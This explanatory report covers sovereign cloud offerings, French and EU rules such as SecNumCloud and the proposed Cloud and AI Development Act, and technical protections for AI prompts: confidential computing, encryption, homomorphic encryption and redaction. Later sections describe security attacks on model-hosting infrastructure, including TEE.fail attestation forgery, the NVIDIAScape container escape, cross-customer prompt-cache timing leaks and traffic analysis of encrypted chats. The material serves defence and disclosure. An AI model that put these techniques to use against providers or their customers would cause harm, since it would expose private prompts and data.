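Cloud companies have responded to fears of foreign orders with products they call sovereign clouds. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit the legal or operational control that foreign governments and companies have over it. The products sold under this name differ widely, and four tests help to tell them apart:

1. Are the servers, including those that hold backups and logs, in the customer's own region?
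2. Do the staff who can open the data or change the software work there too?
3. Does a foreign company own or control the operator?
4. Could the service keep running without foreign software, updates and chips?

The table applies these tests to five services. Executives from Microsoft, Google and AWS described the first four under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

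| Service | Servers | Staff | Control | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Europe, with exceptions | Partly outside Europe | American | American |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU | EU | American | American, but built to run if cut off |
| Bleu | France | French operator | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft software |
| S3NS | France | French operator | Thales | Google software |
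| OVHcloud | Customer's choice | Mostly European | French | Its own and open-source software, some American software, foreign chips |

### Four kinds of sovereign cloud

Microsoft completed its EU Data Boundary in 2025. This mostly settles where the data sit, the first of the five questions about a hosted AI system. Microsoft can still read some of the data and stop the service, and an American court can still order it to disclose what it holds. For its Sovereign Public Cloud, Microsoft also promises that European staff control operations and access and that customers control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. This helps with the second question, who can read the data, but the provider is still American.

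AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with more than 100 services, including AI. AWS says the cloud is physically and operationally separate from its other data centres and would keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That answers the first question and part of the second and fourth (who can stop the service). The third question, whom a government can order to disclose data, is harder because the operator's parent company, Amazon, is American. AWS says its Nitro server hardware prevents its staff from accessing customers' data, so it would have nothing to hand over. This argument is more persuasive for a rented virtual machine than for a model service, where AWS's own software handles the prompts and may keep copies to detect abuse.

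Bleu and S3NS use American technology but have French operators. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software on systems disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu. Thales, a defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state, controls S3NS, where Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Since neither American company is supposed to hold or control the data, an American court would gain little by ordering either one to disclose it. Both services therefore do well on the first three questions where the United States is concerned. The fourth is harder, because an export control could stop new software and security fixes. The service would keep running at first, but it would become less secure each month.

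A European company's own cloud has no American partner but may still depend on American products. OVHcloud, for example, runs one of its high-security services on software from the American company VMware. European ownership does not rule out foreign orders for data either. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for data that OVHcloud stored in France, Britain and Australia, and an Ontario court upheld it in September 2025. The court could assert jurisdiction because OVHcloud does business in Canada. The company's home government also has powers over it.

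Microsoft and Google also sell fully disconnected systems that include AI models. If a customer runs one on its own premises, the supplier has no prompts to disclose, but the system still needs updates.

None of these arrangements answers the fifth question, whether the model behaves as claimed.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. The question was about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the body that buys for schools, town halls and other public services, according to heise's *Not sovereign*.

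He also said that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded and regularly publishes figures on the requests it receives, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. But ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

The testimony is not evidence that Microsoft has given French public data to the US government, although many in Europe treated it as a confession. Any American provider holding readable data would have had to give the same answer.

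The 2026 inquiry, chaired by Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who is challenging the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, returned to the subject. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked Microsoft, AWS and Google whether they would have to hand over data once a judge had rejected their objections. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft contests such demands in court and has never disclosed data from a European public administration. For private companies, she said, there had been one case in three years. AWS said the question had never arisen. Google's representative said the company complies with judges in the countries where it operates, including the United States. Chatelain concluded that Microsoft and AWS would also comply.

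De Bilbao said Microsoft could not produce the data if the customer holds the encryption keys, uses confidential computing, or keeps the data in a cloud certified under France's SecNumCloud rules.

### SecNumCloud

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud label to cloud services that meet its security and legal requirements. Since 2022 these have included protection against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together.

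Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the inquiry that Google cannot qualify because its nationality and capital are American. S3NS qualified in December 2025 after five years of work. Its label lasts three years and covers about thirty services for infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages that let software run on different machines), but not finished applications such as office suites. A buyer that wants to run AI on S3NS should check that the label covers the specific model service, since an operator can sell both certified and uncertified services.

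Article 31 of France's 2024 SREN law requires particularly sensitive government data to be protected against access by non-EU authorities. The Assemblée nationale and the Senate have both worked on a bill on hosting public data that builds on this article.

### The Commission's scoring system

The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 to help public buyers compare services. Digital Watch's *EU sets new rules for cloud sovereignty framework* explains that the framework gives each service a Sovereign European Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 for each of eight objectives, such as legal control, day-to-day operation and supply chain. A buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and then compare the remaining bids by a weighted score.

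A service either passes or fails SecNumCloud, whereas this system allows trade-offs. Once it meets the minimum levels, a service can offset a weak supply chain with high scores in other areas, so a customer worried about one particular risk should look at the separate levels rather than the total. Providers that use American technology can still sell to the Commission. According to Geraud de Lescazes, the Commission has chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for some of its own sensitive needs.

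### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission went further and proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would become a binding EU regulation. The Commission says three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The bill would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria.

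| Level | Who checks | Main requirements | Foreign-controlled provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself, with national authorities reviewing larger companies' evidence | Provider, servers and data in the EU | May qualify, unless its home country demands early reports of software flaws |
| 2 | Independent auditor | Staff and technical support also in the EU | May qualify if it shows that foreign authorities cannot get the data, disrupt the service or impose their sanctions through it |
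| 3 | Independent auditor | Staff are EU citizens | May qualify only if the Commission has recognised its home country |
| 4 | Independent auditor | Full transparency and control over the supply chain | No foreign interference |

The level 1 condition on software flaws would probably exclude Chinese providers, because China requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. From level 2 upwards, auditors would ask for the identity of every direct and indirect shareholder, up to the ultimate owners, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

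The Commission can recognise a country for level 3 only if the country meets six conditions. Among other things, it must have an adequacy decision under the GDPR and no legal means of making providers cut off a service or apply sanctions that EU law does not accept. The United States would struggle to meet the latter condition after the suspension of Fable 5 and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

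All public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Governments would identify activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. An authority that had to switch services would have up to 12 months to do so. It could make an exception if no suitable service existed, if a recent tender had failed, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector workloads should fall into level 2. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the top tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1%.

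Private companies would remain free to choose, so the Lyon insurer would have no new duty. Publicly controlled utility companies also fall outside the purchasing rules, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. However, the Commission could later require risk assessments and protective measures from private companies in highly critical sectors, such as banking and energy.

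### How the bill would treat AI

The bill's definition of cloud services includes remotely hosted AI systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). A public body therefore could not avoid the rules by buying access to a model instead of renting servers. At level 2 and above, nobody could use data generated by the service to train or fine-tune an AI system that a foreign company operates.

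Suppose a public hospital in Lyon wants a model to summarise discharge letters, and the French government assigns this work to level 2. An American provider could place its servers and staff in the EU and delete each letter after use. It would also have to convince an auditor that American authorities could neither obtain the letters nor switch off the model. That would be hard if the provider's own servers handled readable text and an order from Washington could stop the service. A European operator running an open-weight model would get approval much more easily.

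The hospital would learn little from the audit about the model itself. The criteria cover software, which EU law defines as computer code, and exclude hardware. A model's weights are numbers, so it is unclear whether the level 2 checks on foreign software would apply to them. Those checks include source-code audits, which would not reveal a backdoor in the weights anyway. A more useful requirement is a written plan for moving to another product if a foreign supplier fails or its government imposes restrictions.

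The bill is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text. The rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force, so they are unlikely to bind any buyer before 2028. In November 2026, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted the bill to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help European industry grow.

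### Are the rules discriminatory?

The US Chamber of Commerce and American trade officials call such rules discriminatory. They argue that buyers should judge a cloud service by its security, and that ownership limits exclude American companies however well they protect data. The European Parliament briefing on CADA reports similar complaints, mostly from outside the EU, and concern about access to the European market. Google's experience with SecNumCloud supports the claim about exclusion, since no improvement in its security would let Google qualify.

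But a court can order even a provider with excellent security to produce data, and its power to do so often depends on who owns the provider. A test that ignored ownership would miss the risk these rules are meant to address. CADA also leaves American companies more room than some accounts suggest. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says that no US provider can legally meet CADA's standards because of the CLOUD Act. That is wrong about level 1, which does not require protection from foreign disclosure orders, though it may prove right about many hosted AI services at level 2.

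The critics have a better case against another part of the bill, which requires public buyers to give credit for European software and hardware in tenders for innovative cloud and AI services. This would help European industry, but a European-made server does not protect data from an order addressed to its American operator. Under the bill, however, this credit must not decide who wins the tender.

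Others think the bill is too lenient. In its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Eurosmart wants to close level 3 to all foreign-controlled providers, arguing that admitting some would blur the difference between the levels. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026) expect the bill to preserve the status quo, partly because the "public order" threshold would keep many public activities out of the higher levels.

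### Cost, security and American chips

Opponents also say that sovereign clouds cost more, because they duplicate data centres and staff and spread the expense over fewer customers. S3NS took five years to qualify, which suggests that the expense is real. Staying with a large provider has costs too. The IT director of one large organisation told the French inquiry that Microsoft had raised its price by 20% for the same services. De Bilbao attributed increases to better products, higher costs and exchange rates, and said that prices had fallen by about 7.6% in February 2026. A fair comparison would include the cost of leaving a large provider later, possibly in a hurry.

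The large companies also argue that smaller providers cannot match their security teams. AWS told the inquiry that it blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025, and that customers could not achieve the same protection alone. It also helped Ukraine move more than ten petabytes of government data out of reach of Russian attacks in 2022. These are good arguments against keeping everything on one isolated server, but weaker ones against using a certified European cloud with several data centres and a professional security team. A small provider may still be slower to find and fix flaws. For a town hall that is more likely to be attacked by criminals than by a foreign intelligence agency, this drawback could outweigh the legal protection.

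The last objection is that Europe would still depend on American chips and models. The companies say no country can control the whole supply chain, and CADA's criteria partly reflect this by leaving out hardware. But depending on a chip maker carries a different risk from depending on a cloud operator. Nvidia does not receive a hospital's prompts merely because its chips process them, so a court cannot obtain them from Nvidia. An export ban could stop a European operator from buying more chips, but it would not by itself switch off those already installed.

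With models, the risk depends on who holds the weights. A European operator that only resells access to an American developer's model is as exposed to a cut-off as the developer's own customers. The hospital in Lyon should therefore ask who holds the weights as well as who owns the data centre.

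## Encryption and confidential computing for AI workloads

Encryption can limit what a provider is able to disclose. It works well for stored files but much less well for AI, because a language model has to compute on the actual words of a prompt.

Encryption can protect data at rest (stored on a disk), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Most cloud services offer only the first two. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that network encryption hides a prompt from eavesdroppers but not from the company that runs the model, which decrypts it on arrival. A provider that truthfully advertises "encryption at rest and in transit" may still be able to read every prompt.

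### What customer-held keys protect

Storage systems usually encrypt a file or disk with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key. Whoever controls the master key decides who can read the data. In a Google storage system that NCC Group (2024) reviewed, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for keys) creates the master key and never releases it. The data key stays in protected memory only while the disk is in use.

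Cloud companies sell several versions of this under similar names. With "customer-managed" keys, the customer typically controls the settings, but the master key sits in the provider's key service, where the provider's software can use it. With customer-held keys, the master key stays outside the provider's control, for example in a module in the insurer's building in Lyon, and the provider's systems must request each use of it. An order for the insurer's backups would then produce only ciphertext. The insurer can also destroy the key when it leaves the provider, so that any forgotten copies of its data are unreadable.

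This protection ends when the model processes the data. If a claims handler asks about a burst pipe, the insurer has to let the provider's systems decrypt the relevant policy, and the insurer's key may not cover the copy in the provider's abuse-monitoring log. Microsoft's assurance to the French inquiry about customer-held keys was therefore fair for stored files, but not for prompts that a Microsoft model is answering.

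### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by processing data in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator. The insurer could, for example, rent a server with this feature and run an open-weight model on it.

1. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, sets up a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never receives. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, starts in a confidential mode of its own. It shuts the operator's software out of its memory and encrypts its link to the main processor.
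2. The processor measures the software it loads, which means computing a short fingerprint of it. Changing a single line of code gives a different fingerprint.
3. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is attestation. As *C8s* (2026) describes, the GPU produces its own evidence that it is in confidential mode.
4. The insurer's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the version that the insurer approved.
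5. If everything matches, the insurer releases a key to the protected area. The key can open encrypted documents or a fine-tuned model.
6. The prompt arrives encrypted, and software inside the protected area decrypts it. The model runs on readable text and the answer leaves encrypted.
7. The software deletes the prompt.

The last step depends entirely on the code, because the hardware does not stop a program from keeping a log or sending a copy elsewhere. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* acknowledges that users would need to see all the application's source code to trust it, which is sometimes infeasible when the code is proprietary. The measurement may not cover the model's weights, which servers often load later. An insurer that wants to know which model is running should ask whether the measured software checks the weights.

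If the cloud company runs the machine, checks the attestation report and stores the keys, the customer still depends on that company at every step. The insurer can split these roles. Google Cloud lets a protected workload present its attestation result to AWS, so a different company can hold the keys, and NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* describes an option for Intel's verification service to check the report.

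### The cost in speed

Early versions of confidential computing were slow and could not use GPUs. On current hardware, the slowdown is usually small if the software suits it.

| Hardware and task | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors without a GPU, inference | Under 10% in throughput, under 20% in response time | *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) |
| Nvidia H100 GPU, inference | 4–8% in throughput | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
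| Nvidia B200 GPUs, inference, well configured | About 1–3% in throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, inference, standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large gap between the two B200 inference figures comes from communication with the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the GPU calculates just as fast in confidential mode, but each command sent to it takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5 because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a simplified test program that sent about 181 commands per output step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times slower. When the program bundled the commands into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data with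 each other.

Asad and Grunseid's company makes attestation software, so it benefits from a low slowdown figure. But they ran each test on the same machine with and without the protection, and published the bad results as well as the good ones. They did not measure attestation or start-up time. A customer that sends occasional short prompts may also see a larger slowdown than these averages suggest, since *EnclaveX* (2026) found on Nvidia's H200 that the penalty is highest for short inputs and small batches.

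### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers keep no user data after answering. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the server runs only software that Apple has listed in a public log. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software there and records every machine in a ledger that nobody can alter without being detected. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

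Outsiders can examine much of this because Apple publishes the programs its servers run and gives researchers tools to test them on their own computers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described how a researcher used those tools to find a flaw in the software that sets up the servers. An attacker who controlled a server's configuration could plant files on it and divert operational data about inference. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so a device that checked for genuine software would not have detected it. But the researcher might never have found it if Apple had kept the software secret.

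Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Pixel phone features, such as summarising recordings. It handles general computing in protected areas of AMD processors and runs the models on Google's own AI chips, on a locked-down platform. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access the data, which the system discards when the session ends.

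Outsiders could check less of Google's system when it launched in November 2025. Google published fingerprints of the server programs, which let outsiders detect that a program has changed but not see what it does. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Google also paid for an outside review, which took 100 working days. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), found some weaknesses, mostly rated low-risk, and concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. But the reviewers warned that data could still reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it, because the phone relies on Google's internal systems to check most of the servers.

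They considered trust in the hardware designer unavoidable, because the designer could build in a way to extract data. Apple's design reduces this risk by requiring software to appear in a public log. On Google's servers, it also bases attestation for the most sensitive components on at least two independent manufacturers. Users must still trust Apple, which approves the software.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

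In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas in current Intel and AMD server processors. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted data passing through (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. The makers accepted this weakness so that they could encrypt far more memory, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The researchers used the repeated patterns to recover secrets, including an Intel key used for attestation.

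With that key, they could sign a report for a machine that had no protection, and the report passed the customer's checks. They could also present a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. A customer who relied only on valid signatures would have sent its data to an unprotected machine.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel advises customers to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says operators can identify which machines are theirs during attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had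 used the attack outside the laboratory.

The makers' position is reasonable if the customer fears hackers or other tenants. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that someone has to install the device in the machine itself, which is hard in a guarded data centre. But the guards work for the operator, and many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. Despite the protection, the operator could still spy on these customers, but it would take more work because the operator would have to tamper with particular machines instead of opening a log.

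Some attacks need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud host may be able to infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses the processor's shared parts. Intel says developers of the protected software can prevent this by following its guidance. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret that attestation relies on from AMD's older Milan processors. Customers should therefore check which processor generation they are renting as well as whether the attestation report is valid.

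### A lawful order for protected prompts

Suppose an American provider runs a model for the Lyon insurer inside a protected area, with code that stores no prompts. A judge issues a warrant for last month's prompts about one policyholder. The provider has account records, billing data, and perhaps the time and size of each request, which can reveal some information. It has no readable prompts and no key to any ciphertext it kept, so it can comply fully with the warrant without disclosing anything the policyholder wrote. Investigators would have to ask the insurer, which may have its own copies.

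Authorities that want future prompts might ask for an order making the provider change its code to save them. A warrant for stored data does not obviously authorize this. A Section 702 directive or a British capability notice might, but no court has publicly decided whether either could force a provider to rewrite attested software. The closest American precedent is from 2016, when a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew the request after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled.

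If the provider changed the code, the measurement would change too, but whether anyone noticed would depend on who approves new measurements. If the insurer kept its own list of approved versions, its system would refuse to release the key and the claims assistant would stop working. The insurer would know that the code had changed but not why, because an ordinary security update would also change the measurement. It would need someone to examine each new version before approving it. If it approved updates automatically to avoid interruptions, its system would release the key to the altered code.

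In Apple's system, the altered program would have to appear in the public log, where researchers could examine it, which would be difficult to reconcile with a secret order. Apple also designs the system to prevent anyone from directing a chosen person's requests to a particular server, so altering the code on one server would be a poor way to watch one suspect. A secret change would have been easier in Google's system as it stood in late 2025. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google's internal systems could approve a modified server that sends copies of users' data elsewhere. Only the step that hides users' network addresses would then make it harder to target one person.

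Attestation would not detect a report forged with a stolen key, or a chip whose maker built in a way to extract data. A government could in principle pressure the chip maker instead of the cloud provider. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a European sovereign cloud that uses their protected areas still relies on American companies for this part of its security.

Confidential computing strongly protects against orders to hand over past prompts, as long as the code deletes them. If a government can compel new code or physical tampering, it gives the customer at most a chance of noticing, and only if the customer checks the attestation reports itself.

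### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on ciphertext without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. The insurer would encrypt its prompt in Lyon, the provider would run the model on the ciphertext, and the insurer would decrypt the answer. The provider would never have anything readable to disclose, even if it changed its code.

The obstacle is speed. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) took just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate each token (a word or part of a word) with Llama-3-8B. A paragraph of about 150 tokens would therefore take about four hours. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and larger models would take longer.

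Processing a prompt under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) has become faster. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds for a 128-token input on one Nvidia H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a comparable task with the same model on one H100, and 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type. These times cover only processing the prompt, before the model generates any output. An ordinary server does this in a fraction of a second.

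Agyemang and colleagues put the overall slowdown from homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times for all but small models, which rules it out for a claims assistant. It may suit narrow tasks with small models, such as sorting encrypted letters into a few categories overnight.

### Redaction before sending

A cheaper approach is to remove sensitive details from the prompt before sending it. Software on the insurer's own machines finds names, addresses and policy numbers, replaces each with a placeholder such as "PERSON 1", and puts the real values back into the answer. The list linking placeholders to people stays in Lyon. Whether a policy covers a burst pipe rarely depends on the customer's name, so the answer should be about as good.

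Redaction is difficult because it has to catch everything that identifies a person. Agyemang and colleagues tested it on 1,300 invented texts. In texts full of names and numbers, standard tools left 15% of the sensitive items wholly or partly visible. In texts that identified people only indirectly, for example by their job and their spouse's employer, they left 95% visible. The best combination of methods cut the 15% to 0.6%, but mainly because a small model on the user's own computer handled 94% of those requests, so most of the text was never sent. Indirect clues still leaked 44% of the time.

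Heavier editing removes more sensitive facts but also more harmless ones. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) used 514 real emails and essays and counted the facts a reader could still infer after redaction. Blanking out words removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts. The most thorough method, in which a language model rewrote the text twice, removed 81% but kept only 38% of the harmless facts, which would leave too little in a letter for a claims handler to do much with.

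AI also makes it easier to identify people from the text that remains after identifying details are removed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested anonymization methods against AI agents that tried to identify the people behind a set of transcripts. Its own method finds the details that could identify someone and rewrites them. With this method, the agents identified between 0 and 7 of 53 people, and the text kept 72–76% of its usefulness. A standard redaction tool kept the text more useful but left more people identifiable.

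Redaction is worth doing for the insurer despite these gaps, because it works with any provider and details that never leave Lyon cannot appear in the provider's logs. But the insurer should not treat redacted letters as anonymous. A letter about the only bakery in a village that flooded in March identifies the owner without naming anyone, and the model may need the flood and the date to assess the claim.

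## Security flaws in the services that host models

A provider can also expose a customer's data by accident. A vulnerability is an unintended weakness in software or its configuration that lets people do things without permission. Lawful access doesn't require one, because a provider that answers a warrant uses access it already has. Unlike a vulnerability, a backdoor is planted on purpose. Attackers often use a vulnerability to plant a backdoor, so one incident can involve both.

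### Who has to secure what

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides a hosted model into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface, the assembly of each prompt, and the use of the output. With a public API, the provider operates the first three and the customer's developers assemble the prompts. A customer that runs an open-weight model takes over much of the provider's work.

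| Task | Model behind a provider's API | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Keeping customers apart on shared machines | Provider | Provider | Not needed |
| Updating the software that runs the model | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Choosing and checking model files | Provider | Customer | Customer |
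| Protecting accounts, API keys and the customer's own application | Customer | Customer | Customer |

An API customer therefore has to wait for the provider to fix most flaws, and often can't tell whether it has done so.

### An open database at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app reached number one in Apple's App Store in January 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's servers they could reach from the internet, and within minutes they found a database that required no password.

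The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included readable chats and secret API keys. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database, and perhaps used it to get further into DeepSeek's systems. Wiz examined the data but did not attempt either step. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but it is not publicly known whether anyone else had found it first.

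DeepSeek exposed its logs by leaving a database without a password, a configuration mistake that only DeepSeek could have prevented. The database would have been just as exposed in Europe, so this flaw is separate from European regulators' concern about DeepSeek storing chats in China. A company that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers had no data in those logs.

### Customers on the same GPU machine

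Providers often save money by running several customers' software on one machine, each in its own container. Containers share the machine's operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPUs.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this toolkit. While preparing a container, the toolkit runs a set-up program with full administrator rights over the machine. That program accepted some settings from the container, which a malicious customer could use to make it run their own code. The customer would then control the whole machine and could read, steal or alter the data and models of everyone else using it.

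Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2025, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Nvidia published a security bulletin on 15 July, and AWS issued a critical advisory for its own version of Linux two days later. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure may overstate the risk, because Wiz sells cloud security and the flaw is most dangerous where strangers share a GPU machine, which is probably true of far fewer than 37% of environments. Wiz also described a demonstration rather than an attack on real customers. But it had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and it says that flaws of this type let its researchers reach customers' data at two hosting companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

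Nvidia was responsible for the flaw, and whoever ran each machine had to install the update. The provider had to do this on a shared service, but the insurer in Lyon would have had to do it on a server it rents and manages itself. Wiz also blames relying on containers alone, and advises providers to separate customers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Confidential computing could also help if each customer had its own protected area.

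### Prompts in a shared cache

A model starts responding sooner when the provider has already processed and cached the opening of the prompt. If customers share a cache, a quick response can therefore reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in autumn 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it, and the researchers compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one model's cache among all their customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, each for an embedding model. The researchers told the providers, and at least five made changes.

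The problem returned through gateways, companies that sell access to many providers' models through one account. A gateway often forwards all its customers' prompts under its own credentials, so the provider treats them as a single customer and lets them share a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in late 2025 with OpenAI and two smaller providers, Groq and Fireworks. Customers who used these providers directly could not detect each other's prompts. Customers who used OpenRouter, a large gateway, could detect them at all three, although only 4.8% of attempts worked at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

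Fahey sees a gap in responsibility because the providers had separated their customers correctly and the gateway may not have known how the providers cached prompts. Fahey told OpenRouter in November 2025, and it acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply to the invitation to view it. In August 2026, *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still found sharing on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings tested.

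An attacker can usually learn only that a text they already have is in use. For example, a rival insurer with a leaked copy of the Lyon insurer's instructions to its claims assistant could confirm that the copy is genuine. Recovering unknown text is much harder. Sun and colleagues did it once on a live service, for a sequence of eight words that they had planted themselves. The attacker knew that each word was one of four candidates, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per word, the attack would take more than 98,000 requests. The researchers found no stable way to extract arbitrary text.

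Timing attacks also work less well on busy servers. An earlier attack called EarlyBird detected 99% of cached prompts with 0.3% false alarms. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how well response times distinguished cached from uncached prompts on a live server, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.65 under ordinary traffic and fell to 0.53 when other requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time. This gives customers little protection, because many providers state in each response how many tokens came from the cache. Sun and colleagues mainly used that number, which stays accurate on a busy server.

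Gateways could fix most of the problem cheaply. Many prompts open with long public material, such as the standard instructions of a coding tool. Sun and colleagues calculate that sharing only this public part, and separating customers from the first private word onwards, would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%. Separating everything would more than double them. These figures come from replaying recorded conversations, so costs on a live service might differ. Zhou and colleagues found that this limitation is common, since researchers test defences on real services less than half as often as they test attacks. Until gateways make the change, the insurer can supply its own provider keys or buy from the provider directly.

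### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record both.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a chat's topic. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted traffic, trained software to pick out the money-laundering chats, and scored the results on a scale that rewards finding those chats and penalises false alarms. Each model's best score ranged from 71% for one of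 Amazon's models to almost 100% for one of Mistral's.

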